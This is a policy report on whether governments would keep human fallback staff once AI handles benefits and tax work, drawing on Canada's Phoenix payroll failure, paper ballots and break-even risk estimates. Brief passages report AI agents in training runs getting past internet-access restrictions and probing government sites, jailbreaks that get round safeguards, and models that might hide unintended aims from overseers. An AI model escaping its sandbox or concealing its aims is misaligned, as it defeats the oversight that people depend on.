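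The burden of proof seems to have mattered more. An airline that wants to remove a pilot has to persuade a regulator that the flight would be just as safe, whereas in the benefits agency the people who want to keep the standby team have to justify it. The second pilot also shares the flying and checks the other pilot on every flight, so the airline cannot call the second pilot idle.

The cockpit precedent has a further problem. Four of EASA's five concerns are about the remaining pilot, who could fall ill, fall asleep, wake up confused or need to leave the controls. The second pilot is there partly to back up the first. These four concerns would disappear if an aircraft could fly safely with nobody on board, so they give little reason to think that regulators would keep people in reserve behind a machine that needed no human.

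### The return of paper ballots

Voting is a better precedent, because American election officials gave up paper ballots and then brought them back. After the disputed 2000 presidential election discredited punch-card ballots, many states bought touchscreen machines, some of which stored votes only in computer memory. If such a machine recorded votes wrongly, officials had no independent record to count.

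In 2016 almost a quarter of Election Day voters used machines with no paper backup, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Specialists had long worried about such machines, and Russian cyberattacks on election infrastructure that year made the worry a national one. States then replaced the machines quickly, with more than $800 million in federal help, the Brennan Center reported in 2024. The centre estimated that the share of all votes with a paper record rose from 82 per cent in 2016 to 93 per cent in 2020, according to figures quoted by Election Law Blog. Part of that rise came from the increase in postal voting in 2020. The centre expected the share to reach about 98 per cent in 2024.

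The most recent figure is slightly lower. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of ballots have a paper trail, with voters marking 69 per cent of all ballots by hand and 27 per cent using a machine. The difference probably reflects different estimation methods rather than a move away from paper. Votebeat (2025), an election news site, notes that estimates vary. It names Louisiana as the only state without paper ballots statewide, and says a handful of counties in Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana also use paperless machines, often because they can't afford new ones. Sherman (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, lists only Louisiana, where political infighting has helped to delay replacements for years.

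Machines still count most of these ballots, but the paper lets officials recount them without trusting the machine, and they regularly do. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that 49 states audit their elections, and in many of these audits people compare a sample of the paper ballots with the machine's results. In November 2020, Georgia counted all of its roughly 5 million presidential ballots by hand in less than a week, which would have been impossible before it replaced its paperless machines months earlier.

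In 2006, when most Dutch voters used electronic machines, campaigners showed on television that they could tamper with the machines. By 2008 the Dutch government had returned to paper ballots, marked in red pencil and counted by hand.

Elections have an unusual safeguard because every one produces losers with a strong motive to question the count. The losers have lawyers, money and millions of supporters, and each party knows that it may lose next time. A paper record also helps the winners prove that they won.

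Even so, distrust does not guarantee funding for new equipment. Activists want Georgia to abandon its current voting machines, which print a paper ballot, and they held a news conference in January 2026 to press their case. Legislative leaders did not attend, and the governor's $42.3 billion revised budget plan contained no money for a new voting system, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Activists continue to push for paper ballots in Georgia ahead of midterms* (2026).

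Paper ballots also had two practical advantages over a standby team. First, a single burst of funding after a scare can pay for voting equipment that lasts many years, whereas a team needs salaries every year, even after concern has faded. Second, almost anyone can learn to count ballots in an afternoon. The Netherlands could go back to counting by hand without recovering a lost skill, whereas a benefits agency that had dismissed its caseworkers would have to recover one.

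### What a tax or benefits office would have

A benefits office would have a union, but probably a weaker one than the pilots'. Pilots hold licences, and an airline that loses its pilots in a dispute stops flying the same day. Once AI decides the claims, caseworkers can strike without most claimants noticing. They have the most bargaining power before the agency automates, so they should secure any protection they want by then.

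The office would also lack a rule like the one for cockpits unless legislators wrote one. Its failures would be harder to see than a plane crash unless they stopped every payment.

Many refused claimants and taxpayers with unexpected bills will distrust a decision made by a machine. Large companies and rich individuals employ accountants and lawyers who can contest a tax assessment line by line, and they would probably insist on dealing with an official who understood it. Most benefit claimants have little money and no organisation to represent them, and their claims are refused one at a time. I therefore expect a tax office to keep more human expertise than a benefits office, although more people would go hungry if the benefits office failed.

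The demand for a human to appeal to could preserve some skill. Suppose the benefits agency receives 60,000 appeals a year, and an officer who decides each one afresh can handle 1,000. The agency then needs 60 people who can apply the rules without the AI's recommendation, and they would have enough regular work that the treasury couldn't call them idle. They would still be an incomplete fallback, because they would mostly see refusals, and someone else, or the AI, would already have gathered the evidence. If the agency let them start from the AI's summary of the case, they would soon resemble the official who approves 300 decisions a day.

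### Keeping the jobs without the ability

Most of the forces that favour survival protect jobs, but a fallback also needs staff with experience of the work. Suppose the union persuades the benefits agency to keep all 1,000 posts when the AI arrives. The staff move to answering telephones, visiting claimants and handling complaints. Each year 8 per cent of them leave, and the agency keeps headcount at 1,000 by hiring people who have never decided a claim. The number who have ever decided one is 1,000 × 0.92ⁿ after n years, or about 434 after ten years and 189 after twenty.

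If those 434 people could work at half the old pace after a refresher course, they could decide 434,000 cases a year, more than twice as many as the 100-person standby team. A large workforce that is out of practice may be a better fallback than a small one in constant practice, at least for the first decade. But this works only if the agency has also maintained a parallel system and the staff's legal authority to use it, and a union that has saved its members' jobs has no special reason to bargain for either.

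It is also an expensive way to get a fallback. At the old cost of $100,000 per person, the agency would spend $100 million on staff and $4 million on AI, more than it spent before it automated. The arrangement makes sense only if the government wants the telephone calls answered and the visits made anyway. In that case the funding is fairly safe, but it depends on the new work, and managers will train and recruit people for that work.

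A promise not to replace civil servants doesn't guarantee fallback capacity, because it doesn't specify what work they must do. A ministry could keep every post filled and still have no one left who can decide a claim unaided. The two-pilot rule avoids this problem because it specifies the work, so an airline can't comply by moving the second pilot to another job.

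## The view that it would no longer be worth its cost

Suppose a legislature did write a rule like the one for cockpits, requiring the benefits agency to keep 100 caseworkers in regular practice. Some people would say the law made the agency waste $10 million a year. They accept that governments may cut human fallback once AI outperforms staff, and think that at some point governments should.

Few people would want a tax office to employ clerks who can add up long columns of figures by hand in case the computers fail, because the clerks would cost more than any harm they could prevent. Those who would accept cutting human fallback staff still have to say how reliable AI must become before keeping caseworkers in reserve is also not worth the cost, and how an agency could tell when AI is that reliable.

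### Comparing AI with real officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that judging government algorithms realistically means comparing them with the officials who do the work now. They describe human decision-making as an algorithm too, and often a bad one. Officials forget things, get tired and have racial prejudices, and in groups they fall into groupthink or leave the work to others. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version of their argument, adds that working memory can handle only a handful of variables at once.

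They want officials to decide case by case whether to automate, checking that the task suits machine learning and that the results would demonstrably improve on the status quo. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, a University of Pennsylvania law school summary of the article, quotes Coglianese as saying that agencies can make the most of these improvements "with sound planning and risk management".

Standby caseworkers have the same human failings. If the AI stopped for three months, the team of 100 could decide 50,000 claims. At the staff's old error rate of 3 per cent they would get 1,500 wrong, compared with 500 at the AI's usual 1 per cent. A treasury official could fairly ask why the agency pays $10 million a year for the less accurate method. Coglianese and Lai ask whether human or digital algorithms work better. During an outage the human ones do, because the AI decides no claims at all and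 without the team all 50,000 claimants would still be waiting.

An agency also needs some working caseworkers to compare the AI with. Once the last one had left, the 3 per cent figure would describe people who worked under old rules with different claimants. Engstrom and Ho (2019) propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for manual decision, so that agencies, courts and the public can test the machine's output. Their aim is accountability rather than backup. If the benefits agency reserved 1 per cent of its cases, or 20,000 a year, it would need ten caseworkers, who would cost $1 million. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to keep a few people who can decide claims, though far fewer than 100.

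### Whether reviewers improve on a better AI

The best-known evidence is discouraging for anyone who would keep the team so that its caseworkers could review and improve the AI's decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. They registered their plan in advance and searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023.

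On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. The effect, measured as Hedges' g, was −0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of results for the better party working alone. The loss is modest, but one of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected a clear gain.

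This result compares combinations of people and AI with whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose caseworkers decide 97 per cent of claims correctly, the AI decides 99 per cent correctly, and caseworkers who review the AI's answers get 98 per cent right. The combination does better than the caseworkers alone, but it counts as a loss because the agency would have made fewer mistakes by using the AI alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, wrongly reports at one point that combinations did worse than either people or AI alone.

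Within that average, combinations of people and AI tended to gain where people outperformed AI to begin with, and to lose where AI was better. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Both findings count against human review at an agency whose AI outperforms its staff at deciding claims, although reviewers might still help with unusual cases, such as pensions from two countries, where the caseworkers are better. The experiments all predate the current generation of AI, so the size of the loss may have changed.

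However, Vaccaro and colleagues studied people working with AI, whereas a standby team has to work without it. The people who worked alone in these experiments are a closer match, but the experiments weren't designed to measure how well someone does a job after years of leaving it to a machine. The study is therefore limited evidence about whether the team could replace the AI. It does give the agency less reason to expect that the team could pay for itself by reviewing decisions in the meantime, so the agency would have to justify most of the $10 million by how much the team would help when the AI fails.

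### What the team would have to prevent

Suppose the AI fails for three months and 500,000 claims go undecided. If the delay does $1,000 of harm per claim on average, in debts, evictions and illness, the failure costs $500 million. Suppose also that the standby team would prevent half of this harm. The agency pays for the team whether or not the AI fails, so the team is worth its cost only if

yearly chance of failure × $250 million > $10 million

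The fallback team is therefore worth its cost only if the chance of AI failure is above 10/250, or 4 per cent a year. An agency can calculate this break-even failure rate by dividing the team's yearly cost by the harm the team would prevent in a failure.

It is generous to assume that the team would prevent half the harm, because it could decide only 50,000 of the 500,000 claims. Those claims would have to carry an average of $5,000 of harm each, against about $556 for each of the others. This is possible if the team can pick out the claimants with no other income. If it has to take claims in order of arrival, it would prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the break-even rate would rise to 20 per cent. The agency would then need 400 extra caseworkers to prevent half the harm.

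For many functions, keeping fallback staff would cost more than it saves. Suppose a failure at a fishing licence office would cost $2 million, and a team that would prevent half of that loss costs $500,000 a year. The AI would have to fail at least every other year to justify the team.

The benefits agency may also have a cheaper form of protection. During a failure, it could keep paying everyone whose claim was due for renewal and correct mistakes later. If this prevented $300 million of harm at almost no yearly cost, a team that prevented half of the remaining $200 million would break even only at a 10 per cent yearly chance of failure. New claimants would still depend on the team, since they have no earlier payment to continue.

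### Estimating the risk from quiet years

An agency has to estimate the chance that its AI will fail badly next year. The simplest method divides past failures by past years, but this gives a risk of zero after one good year. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is more cautious. After s failures in n years, it puts the chance of a failure in the next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/(k + 2) after k years with no failures.

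The rule has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a failure and one without. More formally, an official begins by treating every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of k quiet years at a given rate is (1 − p)ᵏ, so low rates become more credible as quiet years accumulate. Averaging p with these weights gives

∫ p(1 − p)ᵏ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 2)

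where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The estimate starts at 50 per cent and falls to 8.3 per cent after ten quiet years. It reaches the break-even rate of 4 per cent after 23 years and falls below it after 24, to 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. An official who followed the rule would then cut the team. If the team would prevent only a quarter of the harm, perhaps because its skills had faded, the break-even rate would be 8 per cent and she would cut the team after 11 years.

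| Cost of a failure | Share the team would prevent | Break-even failure rate | Quiet years until the estimate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | A tenth | 20% | 4 |
| $500 million | A quarter | 8% | 11 |
| $500 million | Half | 4% | 24 |
| $2 billion | Half | 1% | 99 |
| $5 billion | Half | 0.4% | 249 |

The number of years without a failure needed to justify cutting the team grows almost in proportion to the possible loss. If a failure would cost $5 billion, an official who followed this rule would never see enough of them to cut the team. Two officials could therefore agree about how often the AI fails but disagree about whether to keep the team, because one is thinking of a bad month and the other of a collapse in payments that lasts all winter.

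A supporter of the cut could object that Laplace's rule starts from an absurd assumption, since nobody would hand 2 million cases to a system with an even chance of failing badly in its first year. The official in the earlier example, who thought yearly risks of 10 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely, would put the risk below 4 per cent after eight quiet years, a third of the time Laplace's rule requires. But if a failure would cost $2 billion, she would never cut the team, because she never considered a risk below 1 per cent. When the record is short, the decision depends heavily on what the official believed beforehand.

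Even 24 years without a failure would not show that the risk was low. If the true risk were 4 per cent a year, an agency would have a 38 per cent chance of seeing no failure in that time. It would need 74 years without a failure to rule out a 4 per cent risk by the usual 95 per cent standard. The agency doesn't have to wait for that much certainty before saving money, but a minister who cut the fallback capacity after 24 years would be acting on a best guess.

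### What happened to AI customers in 2026

Laplace's rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year and that an official has no evidence except the count of failures. Neither assumption fits an agency that rents its AI from a supplier.

OpenAI had supplied models to the coding tool Cursor for nearly four years when Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end the contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November, and that it would not supply future models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. By Laplace's rule, four years without a cutoff would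 have put the risk of one in the fifth year at one in six. Anyone who knew about the purchase and the long feud between Musk and OpenAI would have put it much higher.

In June, customers of another supplier, Anthropic, lost access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without notice. The US government, citing national security, had ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 in the afternoon, and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but disputed that the jailbreak was serious. The company began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once the government had lifted the restrictions,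 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, according to two people quoted anonymously in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). TechSpot reports that in February the Trump administration had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The models still worked in both cases, so an agency could not have foreseen the loss of access from its record of accurate decisions.

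In September OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. An agent in a training run had got past a restriction on internet access. Inference means running a trained model, so the wording could cover customers' use, but neither IANS nor Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that any customer lost service. OpenAI had paused some inference in its research clusters after an earlier incident in July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The September pause was probably internal too.

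An agency can still learn something about its risk from an internal pause. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. This gap in the safety case may well have existed while nothing was going wrong, in which case the quiet period showed only that no agent had yet found it. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again.

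An agency with a short record may gain little evidence by counting other agencies' years without an interruption if they all use the same model, because one order could stop them all at once. Fifty agencies with one such year each may have little more than one year of evidence between them. The agency will also change models many times in 24 years, and each new model will start with no record.

The events of 2026 made the news because they were unusual, and the damage was limited, so they do not show that an agency should expect a $500 million failure. Nineteen days without AI would leave about 104,000 of the benefits agency's claims undecided, and even at $1,000 each the harm would be $104 million. Cursor had 76 days' notice, and its chief executive said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of its traffic. Withdrawals may be more common than one agency's record of no withdrawals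 would suggest, but much less harmful to a customer who can use something else.

### A second AI as the backup

The fallback doesn't have to be a caseworker. Suppose the benefits agency could keep a second AI ready for $1 million a year. The second AI could take on all 2 million cases, while the standby team could take on a tenth of them.

The June suspension gives this plan some support. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Defense One reports that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of the technology. Cursor's users would also be able to reach OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, according to International Business Times. An agency with a tested way of switching models could have got through either episode without falling back on caseworkers.

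The plan would fail if one cause disabled both the main AI and its backup. Suppose each AI has a 4 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.16 per cent of years. If a quarter of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, both fail in 1.12 per cent of years, seven times as often. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that are shared the beta factor. When it is this large, a more reliable backup hardly helps. Halving the backup's own failure rate would reduce the chance of losing both only to 1.06 per cent, whereas halving the shared fraction would reduce it to 0.64 per cent.

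Two AI systems can have the same weaknesses. Products with different names may run on the same model, so both could misread the rule on lodgers. Models from rival companies may run in the same data centre or take claimants' earnings from the same faulty database. An attacker who finds a way round one model's safeguards may be able to use it on another. Anthropic suspects that no supplier can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

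Suppliers may also have problems at around the same time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported a pause at Anthropic only weeks after OpenAI's first. Anthropic also warned that the standard behind the June order, if applied across the industry, would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. The company had an obvious interest in making the order look unreasonable, and the order covered only its own two models. But if a foreign government rented one American model and kept another as a backup, both would be exposed to American export controls.

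An agency can reduce this overlap by choosing its backup carefully. An older open-source model on the government's own computers, which the UAE's platform is meant to allow, would keep running after an export order or a supplier's bankruptcy, but it would still produce wrong results if someone corrupted the earnings data.

A standby team is less likely than a second AI to fail at the same time as the main AI, provided that the team has its own access to the files. But the team would be needed much less often if the agency had a second AI. If both systems fail in 1.1 per cent of years, a team that prevents $250 million of harm in each of those years is worth about $2.8 million a year on average, far less than its $10 million cost. On these figures, the agency should buy the second AI and let the team go.

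Losing both AI systems would probably be much worse than losing one, and that would change the answer. A fault that disables both may also stop the tax and health offices, so claimants could lose several kinds of help at once and no agency would have staff to lend. If such a failure cost $1.8 billion instead of $500 million, the team would again be worth its $10 million.

Weighing the cost of human fallback capacity against its expected benefit is least useful for the danger that a system stops obeying the elected government. Two models trained in similar ways could have the same unintended aims, in which case replacing one with the other would not help. An agency also could not estimate this risk by counting years without an incident, because a system that was hiding its aims would cause no incidents either.

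## What governments have done with staff when they automated

Canada's federal government eliminated 1,200 of its roughly 2,000 pay adviser positions before the system meant to replace them had paid anyone. An official who followed Laplace's rule, by contrast, would want an AI system to work reliably for many years before she let its human backup go.

That system was Phoenix, which the government launched in 2016. It is payroll software that follows programmed rules, not AI. But it is a rare case in which a government cut staff because it expected automation to do their work, and public auditors then examined the results in detail.

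### Canada's pay advisers

In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. Each department had its own pay advisers, who entered changes such as promotions and parental leave, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the government cut 1,200 pay adviser posts from 46 departments between May 2012 and early 2016. A new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, took over the work with 460 advisers and 90 support staff. The government expected to save C$70 million a year.

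Most of that saving depended on each adviser doing far more work. Advisers had handled an average of 184 employees' files each. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected 200 after it centralised the work and 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015 the advisers in Miramichi were handling only about 150, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The audit attributes this largely to a lack of training and experience, since many of the old advisers had not moved to New Brunswick. The pay centre could therefore handle about 69,000 files, but it already had 92,000 and the department was about to send it another 92,000. The department did not hire more advisers or lower its expectations.

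The table shows how many pay requests were outstanding in the departments that relied on the pay centre.

| Date | Stage of the project | Outstanding requests |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Pay centre finishes hiring | 41,774 |
| January 2016 | Last month before Phoenix | 95,589 |
| April 2016 | Second group of departments moves to Phoenix | 206,223 |
| June 2017 | Phoenix has run for 16 months | 494,534 |

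The staff cuts had started to do damage before Phoenix launched. The queue more than doubled in the year before the launch. Some of that growth came from departments transferring their existing requests to Miramichi, but the Auditor General also found that centralisation was making the queue longer.

### No way back

IBM, the contractor, said in 2012 that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives running the project removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. They also cut the time between introducing Phoenix in the first and second groups of departments from seven months to two. They had planned a trial with one department, but cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and they couldn't reschedule without delaying the launch.

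The Canadian government finished a contingency plan for its Phoenix pay system less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while someone fixed the problem, but the plan did not specify who would fix it or how. It dealt mostly with what to do if Phoenix stopped working. Phoenix kept working but paid people the wrong amounts, so the plan was of little use.

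On 11 February 2016 Gartner, a consulting firm hired by another part of the government, recommended starting with departments whose pay was simpler and running the old system in parallel in case anything went wrong. The executives launched Phoenix 13 days later without considering this advice.

By then the government might have struggled to follow it anyway. In late January, department officials had told their senior colleagues that delay would be risky, partly because there was too little money and too few pay advisers to keep the old system running. The officials were arguing for the launch, so they may have exaggerated. But with 1,200 posts gone, the claim was plausible, and the cuts had become a reason to launch the system meant to replace the advisers.

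The department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem. By April 2017, 51 per cent of employees in the auditors' sample had an error in their pay, compared with 30 per cent a year earlier. Departments reported that the government owed $228 million to 51,000 people, and that another 59,000 people owed it $295 million.

### What rebuilding took

By mid-2017 the government had hired, reassigned or planned to hire close to 1,400 people to deal with the errors, more than the number of posts it had eliminated. It expected to spend $540 million over three years, equal to almost eight years of the promised savings. It also had to give up $210 million in planned cuts to departments' budgets over three years so that departments could pay for advisers.

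The Auditor General warned that $540 million would not be enough. By 2026 Phoenix had cost about $5 billion (CityNews, *Public servant 'scared' to retire due to problems with Phoenix pay system*, 2026), which is 71 times the annual savings the government had hoped for.

Hiring people did not quickly restore the old service. The pay centre processed more requests than it received in only two of the first 16 months after the launch. Advisers told the auditors that they lacked training and often did not know why Phoenix had rejected a request. In September 2025 the backlog was still more than 233,000 transactions, affecting over 133,000 employees, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). Two thirds were more than a year old. This backlog counts only work that has missed its deadline, so it is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

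By 25 March 2026 the number of transactions waiting at the pay centre had fallen 65 per cent from its peak, according to the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). But some employees are still finding out about old errors. CityNews interviewed a public servant who said she was scared to retire. She had learned in February 2026 that she owed the government about $10,500 because someone had entered her details wrongly when she received back pay in 2019.

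Whether it was worth keeping the old arrangements for another year depended on the likelihood and cost of a failure. Suppose the extra year would have cost $140 million, twice the expected annual saving, and would have halved the cost of a failure. If officials expected a failure to cost $540 million, the extra year was worth paying for only if the chance of failure was above 52 per cent (140/270). If they expected it to cost $5 billion, the threshold was 5.6 per cent (140/2,500). The executives knew that Phoenix lacked important functions and had failed some of its tests, so the chance of failure may have been above even 52 per cent. But nobody in 2016 was likely to expect a failure to cost $5 billion.

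### How much the missing advisers mattered

The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union, blames the cuts for the length of the crisis. In a statement on the tenth anniversary of the launch, PIPSC (2026) said that when Phoenix began to fail, "the expertise needed to fix it was no longer there". A union has an interest in blaming staff cuts, and bad software could have caused much of the trouble without them. Phoenix had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules, and its makers had left out functions it needed from the first day.

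The other 55 departments moved to Phoenix but kept their own advisers, about 800 in all. If they had far fewer problems than the departments that lost theirs, the loss of staff would look like the main cause. But they could not give the Auditor General figures on their outstanding requests. The government began collecting those figures in spring 2017 and had not finished when the audit ended.

The available evidence suggests that keeping the advisers was not enough. The auditors examined seven departments that used Phoenix, two of which processed their own pay. All seven had significant difficulty giving Phoenix accurate information on time. Advisers also depended on Phoenix, and they could not use parts of it for about five in every ten working days because it was calculating pay. The 55 departments had skilled people but no parallel system for them to use.

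Statistics Canada kept its existing pay system running alongside the new one for the temporary workers it hired for the 2016 census. The Auditor General mentions this in one sentence and does not report how well it worked. These workers probably have simpler pay than nurses or prison officers, so the example shows only that an agency could keep an old system running for one group of employees.

The same audit describes a similar failure in Australia. In March 2010, Queensland's health department launched a payroll system for its 78,000 employees, many of whom soon received the wrong pay. The recovery required more than 1,000 staff and contractors and cost over $1.2 billion. The audit does not mention staff cuts before the launch, so bad payroll software alone may cause a crisis this large. In Canada, the cuts probably made the failure worse and slower to repair, rather than causing it.

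### Running Dayforce beside Phoenix

Canada is now replacing Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce, and this time it is testing the two side by side. It began a first round in November 2025, comparing what each system would pay the same employees for the same periods, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). It scheduled a larger round for April to June 2026. Three organisations will move first, in 2027, and only after more parallel pay runs, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, a page of answers to employees' questions. Gartner recommended a similar approach in 2016.

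These tests check Dayforce before it launches but do not provide a backup afterwards. Phoenix will keep running until every department has moved, but only to pay people in the departments that are still waiting. The government will also keep data in Phoenix until then, which would make it easier for a department to switch back to it. Neither document describes a procedure for switching back.

In January 2026 the department decided to finish the move from Phoenix to Dayforce by March 2031 instead of 2034, to limit the cost and complexity of operating both systems. The Auditor General warned that a shorter schedule could leave less time to test Dayforce, train staff and clear the backlog. The supplier of Phoenix could end support in 2036 at the earliest, so it is not forcing the department to move faster.

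Shortening the overlap was not reckless. Several years is still far longer than the two months between the first and second groups in 2016, the Auditor General concluded that officials were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay, and running two payrolls for longer has its own risks. But if the government shortened the overlap even after a $5 billion failure, a benefits agency without that experience would find it even harder to defend a parallel system.

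The next finance minister may also have less information about what the failure cost. Another union, the Public Service Alliance of Canada, says on its page *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix* that the Treasury Board recommended that the government stop publicly reporting the costs of Phoenix.

Canada is cutting public service jobs again, and every departure creates work for the pay system, such as processing severance and payments for unused leave. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the government trained nearly 400 pay advisers to handle these cases. A government that cut staff in many agencies at once could give its benefits and pay offices more work just as those offices were changing systems.

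### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a new system called MiDAS decide that claimants had committed fraud without any official looking at the case. The state later reviewed these fraud findings and reversed about 85 per cent of those MiDAS had made alone and 44 per cent of those made with some staff involvement. By then the agency had seized people's wages and tax refunds. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a lawsuit.

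The agency also cut staff in this period, but falling unemployment was reducing both its workload and its federal funding, so it is hard to tell how many of the cuts were due to MiDAS. The case is better evidence about human oversight. Staff who took part in decisions let through a great many false accusations. They may have prevented some, although they may also have dealt with different kinds of cases from those decided without staff.

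Michigan took work back from its automated system more easily than Canada did. In 2015 it stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings and required staff to make them again. A government can pause fraud accusations for several months without much harm, but it has to keep paying its employees while it looks for someone to run the payroll. Fallback capacity matters most for work that can't wait, and an agency that has successfully paused less urgent work may be overconfident about its ability to take back the rest.

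### Savings before the AI plan

The Dutch government decided how much to save before deciding how AI would help. On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg, the minister responsible for government efficiency, told parliament that the national government would save €900 million on its own organisation in 2027. Savings are to reach €3.5 billion a year from 2035, which the government estimates is equivalent to 25,000 full-time jobs, according to Parkstad Actueel's *Kabinet wil 25.000 arbeidsplaatsen bij Rijk schrappen en miljarden bezuinigen* (2026). Ministers will present their targets and savings plans for AI in the first quarter of 2027, according to the government's announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet werkt aan slagvaardige overheid* (2026).

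Only part of the €900 million depends on AI. The government also plans to sell surplus buildings, standardise its computer systems, buy more goods jointly and provide one desk for every two employees. It also wants to abolish or simplify at least 500 rules a year, which would reduce the work for both people and computers.

Simpler rules would also give a standby team less to remember. Canada learned from Phoenix that it should simplify its pay rules before introducing another system. Yet by September 2025 it had not agreed with the unions on most of the changes, so the department is customising Dayforce to handle the old rules. The Dutch may have similar trouble. Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, expects politicians to keep adding rules because they keep having new ambitions, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?*.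 If they do, the government may cut staff whose work still needs doing.

Van der Meer also objects that the government started with an amount of money. He would first ask each ministry why it hired the people who joined in the past six years and what they have achieved. Van der Burg has not said which departments will lose staff, and Parkstad Actueel expects more detail in the spring budget memorandum. But The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026) reports that his letter warns some departments could face reductions of 45 or even 60 per cent. He gives tax as an example of where AI could help, because digital systems could check many returns with fewer staff. The government has not yet decided which work to hand over, so it can hardly have planned who would take that work back.

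Some details of the plan would affect a fallback. Van der Burg wants to use Dutch and European suppliers as far as possible, which would reduce the risk of a foreign government cutting off an AI system. The government also wants fewer policy evaluations, so it may be harder to find out whether the AI works. It is also considering letting rules lapse unless the responsible ministry can show they are still needed. If that applied to a legal duty to keep standby staff, the ministry would have to defend the duty after years in which nobody had needed them.

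This is the second time in two years that a Dutch government has announced savings before explaining AI's part in them. In March 2025 an earlier cabinet set a 22 per cent savings target, worth €1 billion a year, and said AI could contribute in ways it would describe later (Rijksoverheid, 2025). That cabinet did not freeze hiring, and it said that filling vacancies from within the government would preserve expertise. Headcount still reached a record at the end of 2025. The new plan may also fail to reduce headcount, so for now it is evidence only of what ministers intend.

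New Zealand plans to cut 8,700 government jobs. It has less than a third of the Dutch population, so its cut is slightly larger per person than the Dutch one. A total like this does not separate the tasks that will pass to AI from those the government will stop doing, and only the tasks that pass to AI need a fallback.

Britain has been vaguer. The Treasury recently announced £16 billion in efficiencies and savings and mentioned AI, but did not say how much of the total it would provide, the Straits Times reports. The same article cites a 2025 report by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that found governments' AI projects "often remain in pilot phases". Any government that budgets for large savings from AI now is relying mostly on forecasts, as Canada did.

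### Whether a better system would change the decision

Phoenix and MiDAS both did worse than the people they replaced. They show what can happen when a government automates before it has proof that the system works, but this report is about what a government would do after years of success.

One could argue that success would make cuts more likely. Canada eliminated 1,200 posts on the basis of a forecast, so it would surely have eliminated them after ten years of accurate pay, when the saving would have been the same and the justification much better. If Phoenix had worked for 15 years before failing, it would first have saved $1.05 billion. That is almost twice the $540 million that the government originally expected to spend on repairs, though only about a fifth of the eventual bill. Even people who regret the cuts to Canada's pay advisers might have approved of them then.

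This argument is convincing about the main workforce, but less so about a standby team. Canada cut the advisers because it expected their work to disappear, not because it had decided to give up a deliberately created fallback. A government that had already gone from 1,000 caseworkers to a standby team of 100 would save less money by cutting the team, and would have a clearer idea of what those people were for. Phoenix is not direct evidence about that choice. Like LORAN-C, it is also famous because it went wrong, so it may not be typical.

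In another respect, Phoenix may make rebuilding look easier than it would be after years of successful automation. It failed immediately, while 800 advisers were still working in other departments and many former advisers still remembered the pay rules. Far fewer such people would be available if a system failed after 15 good years.

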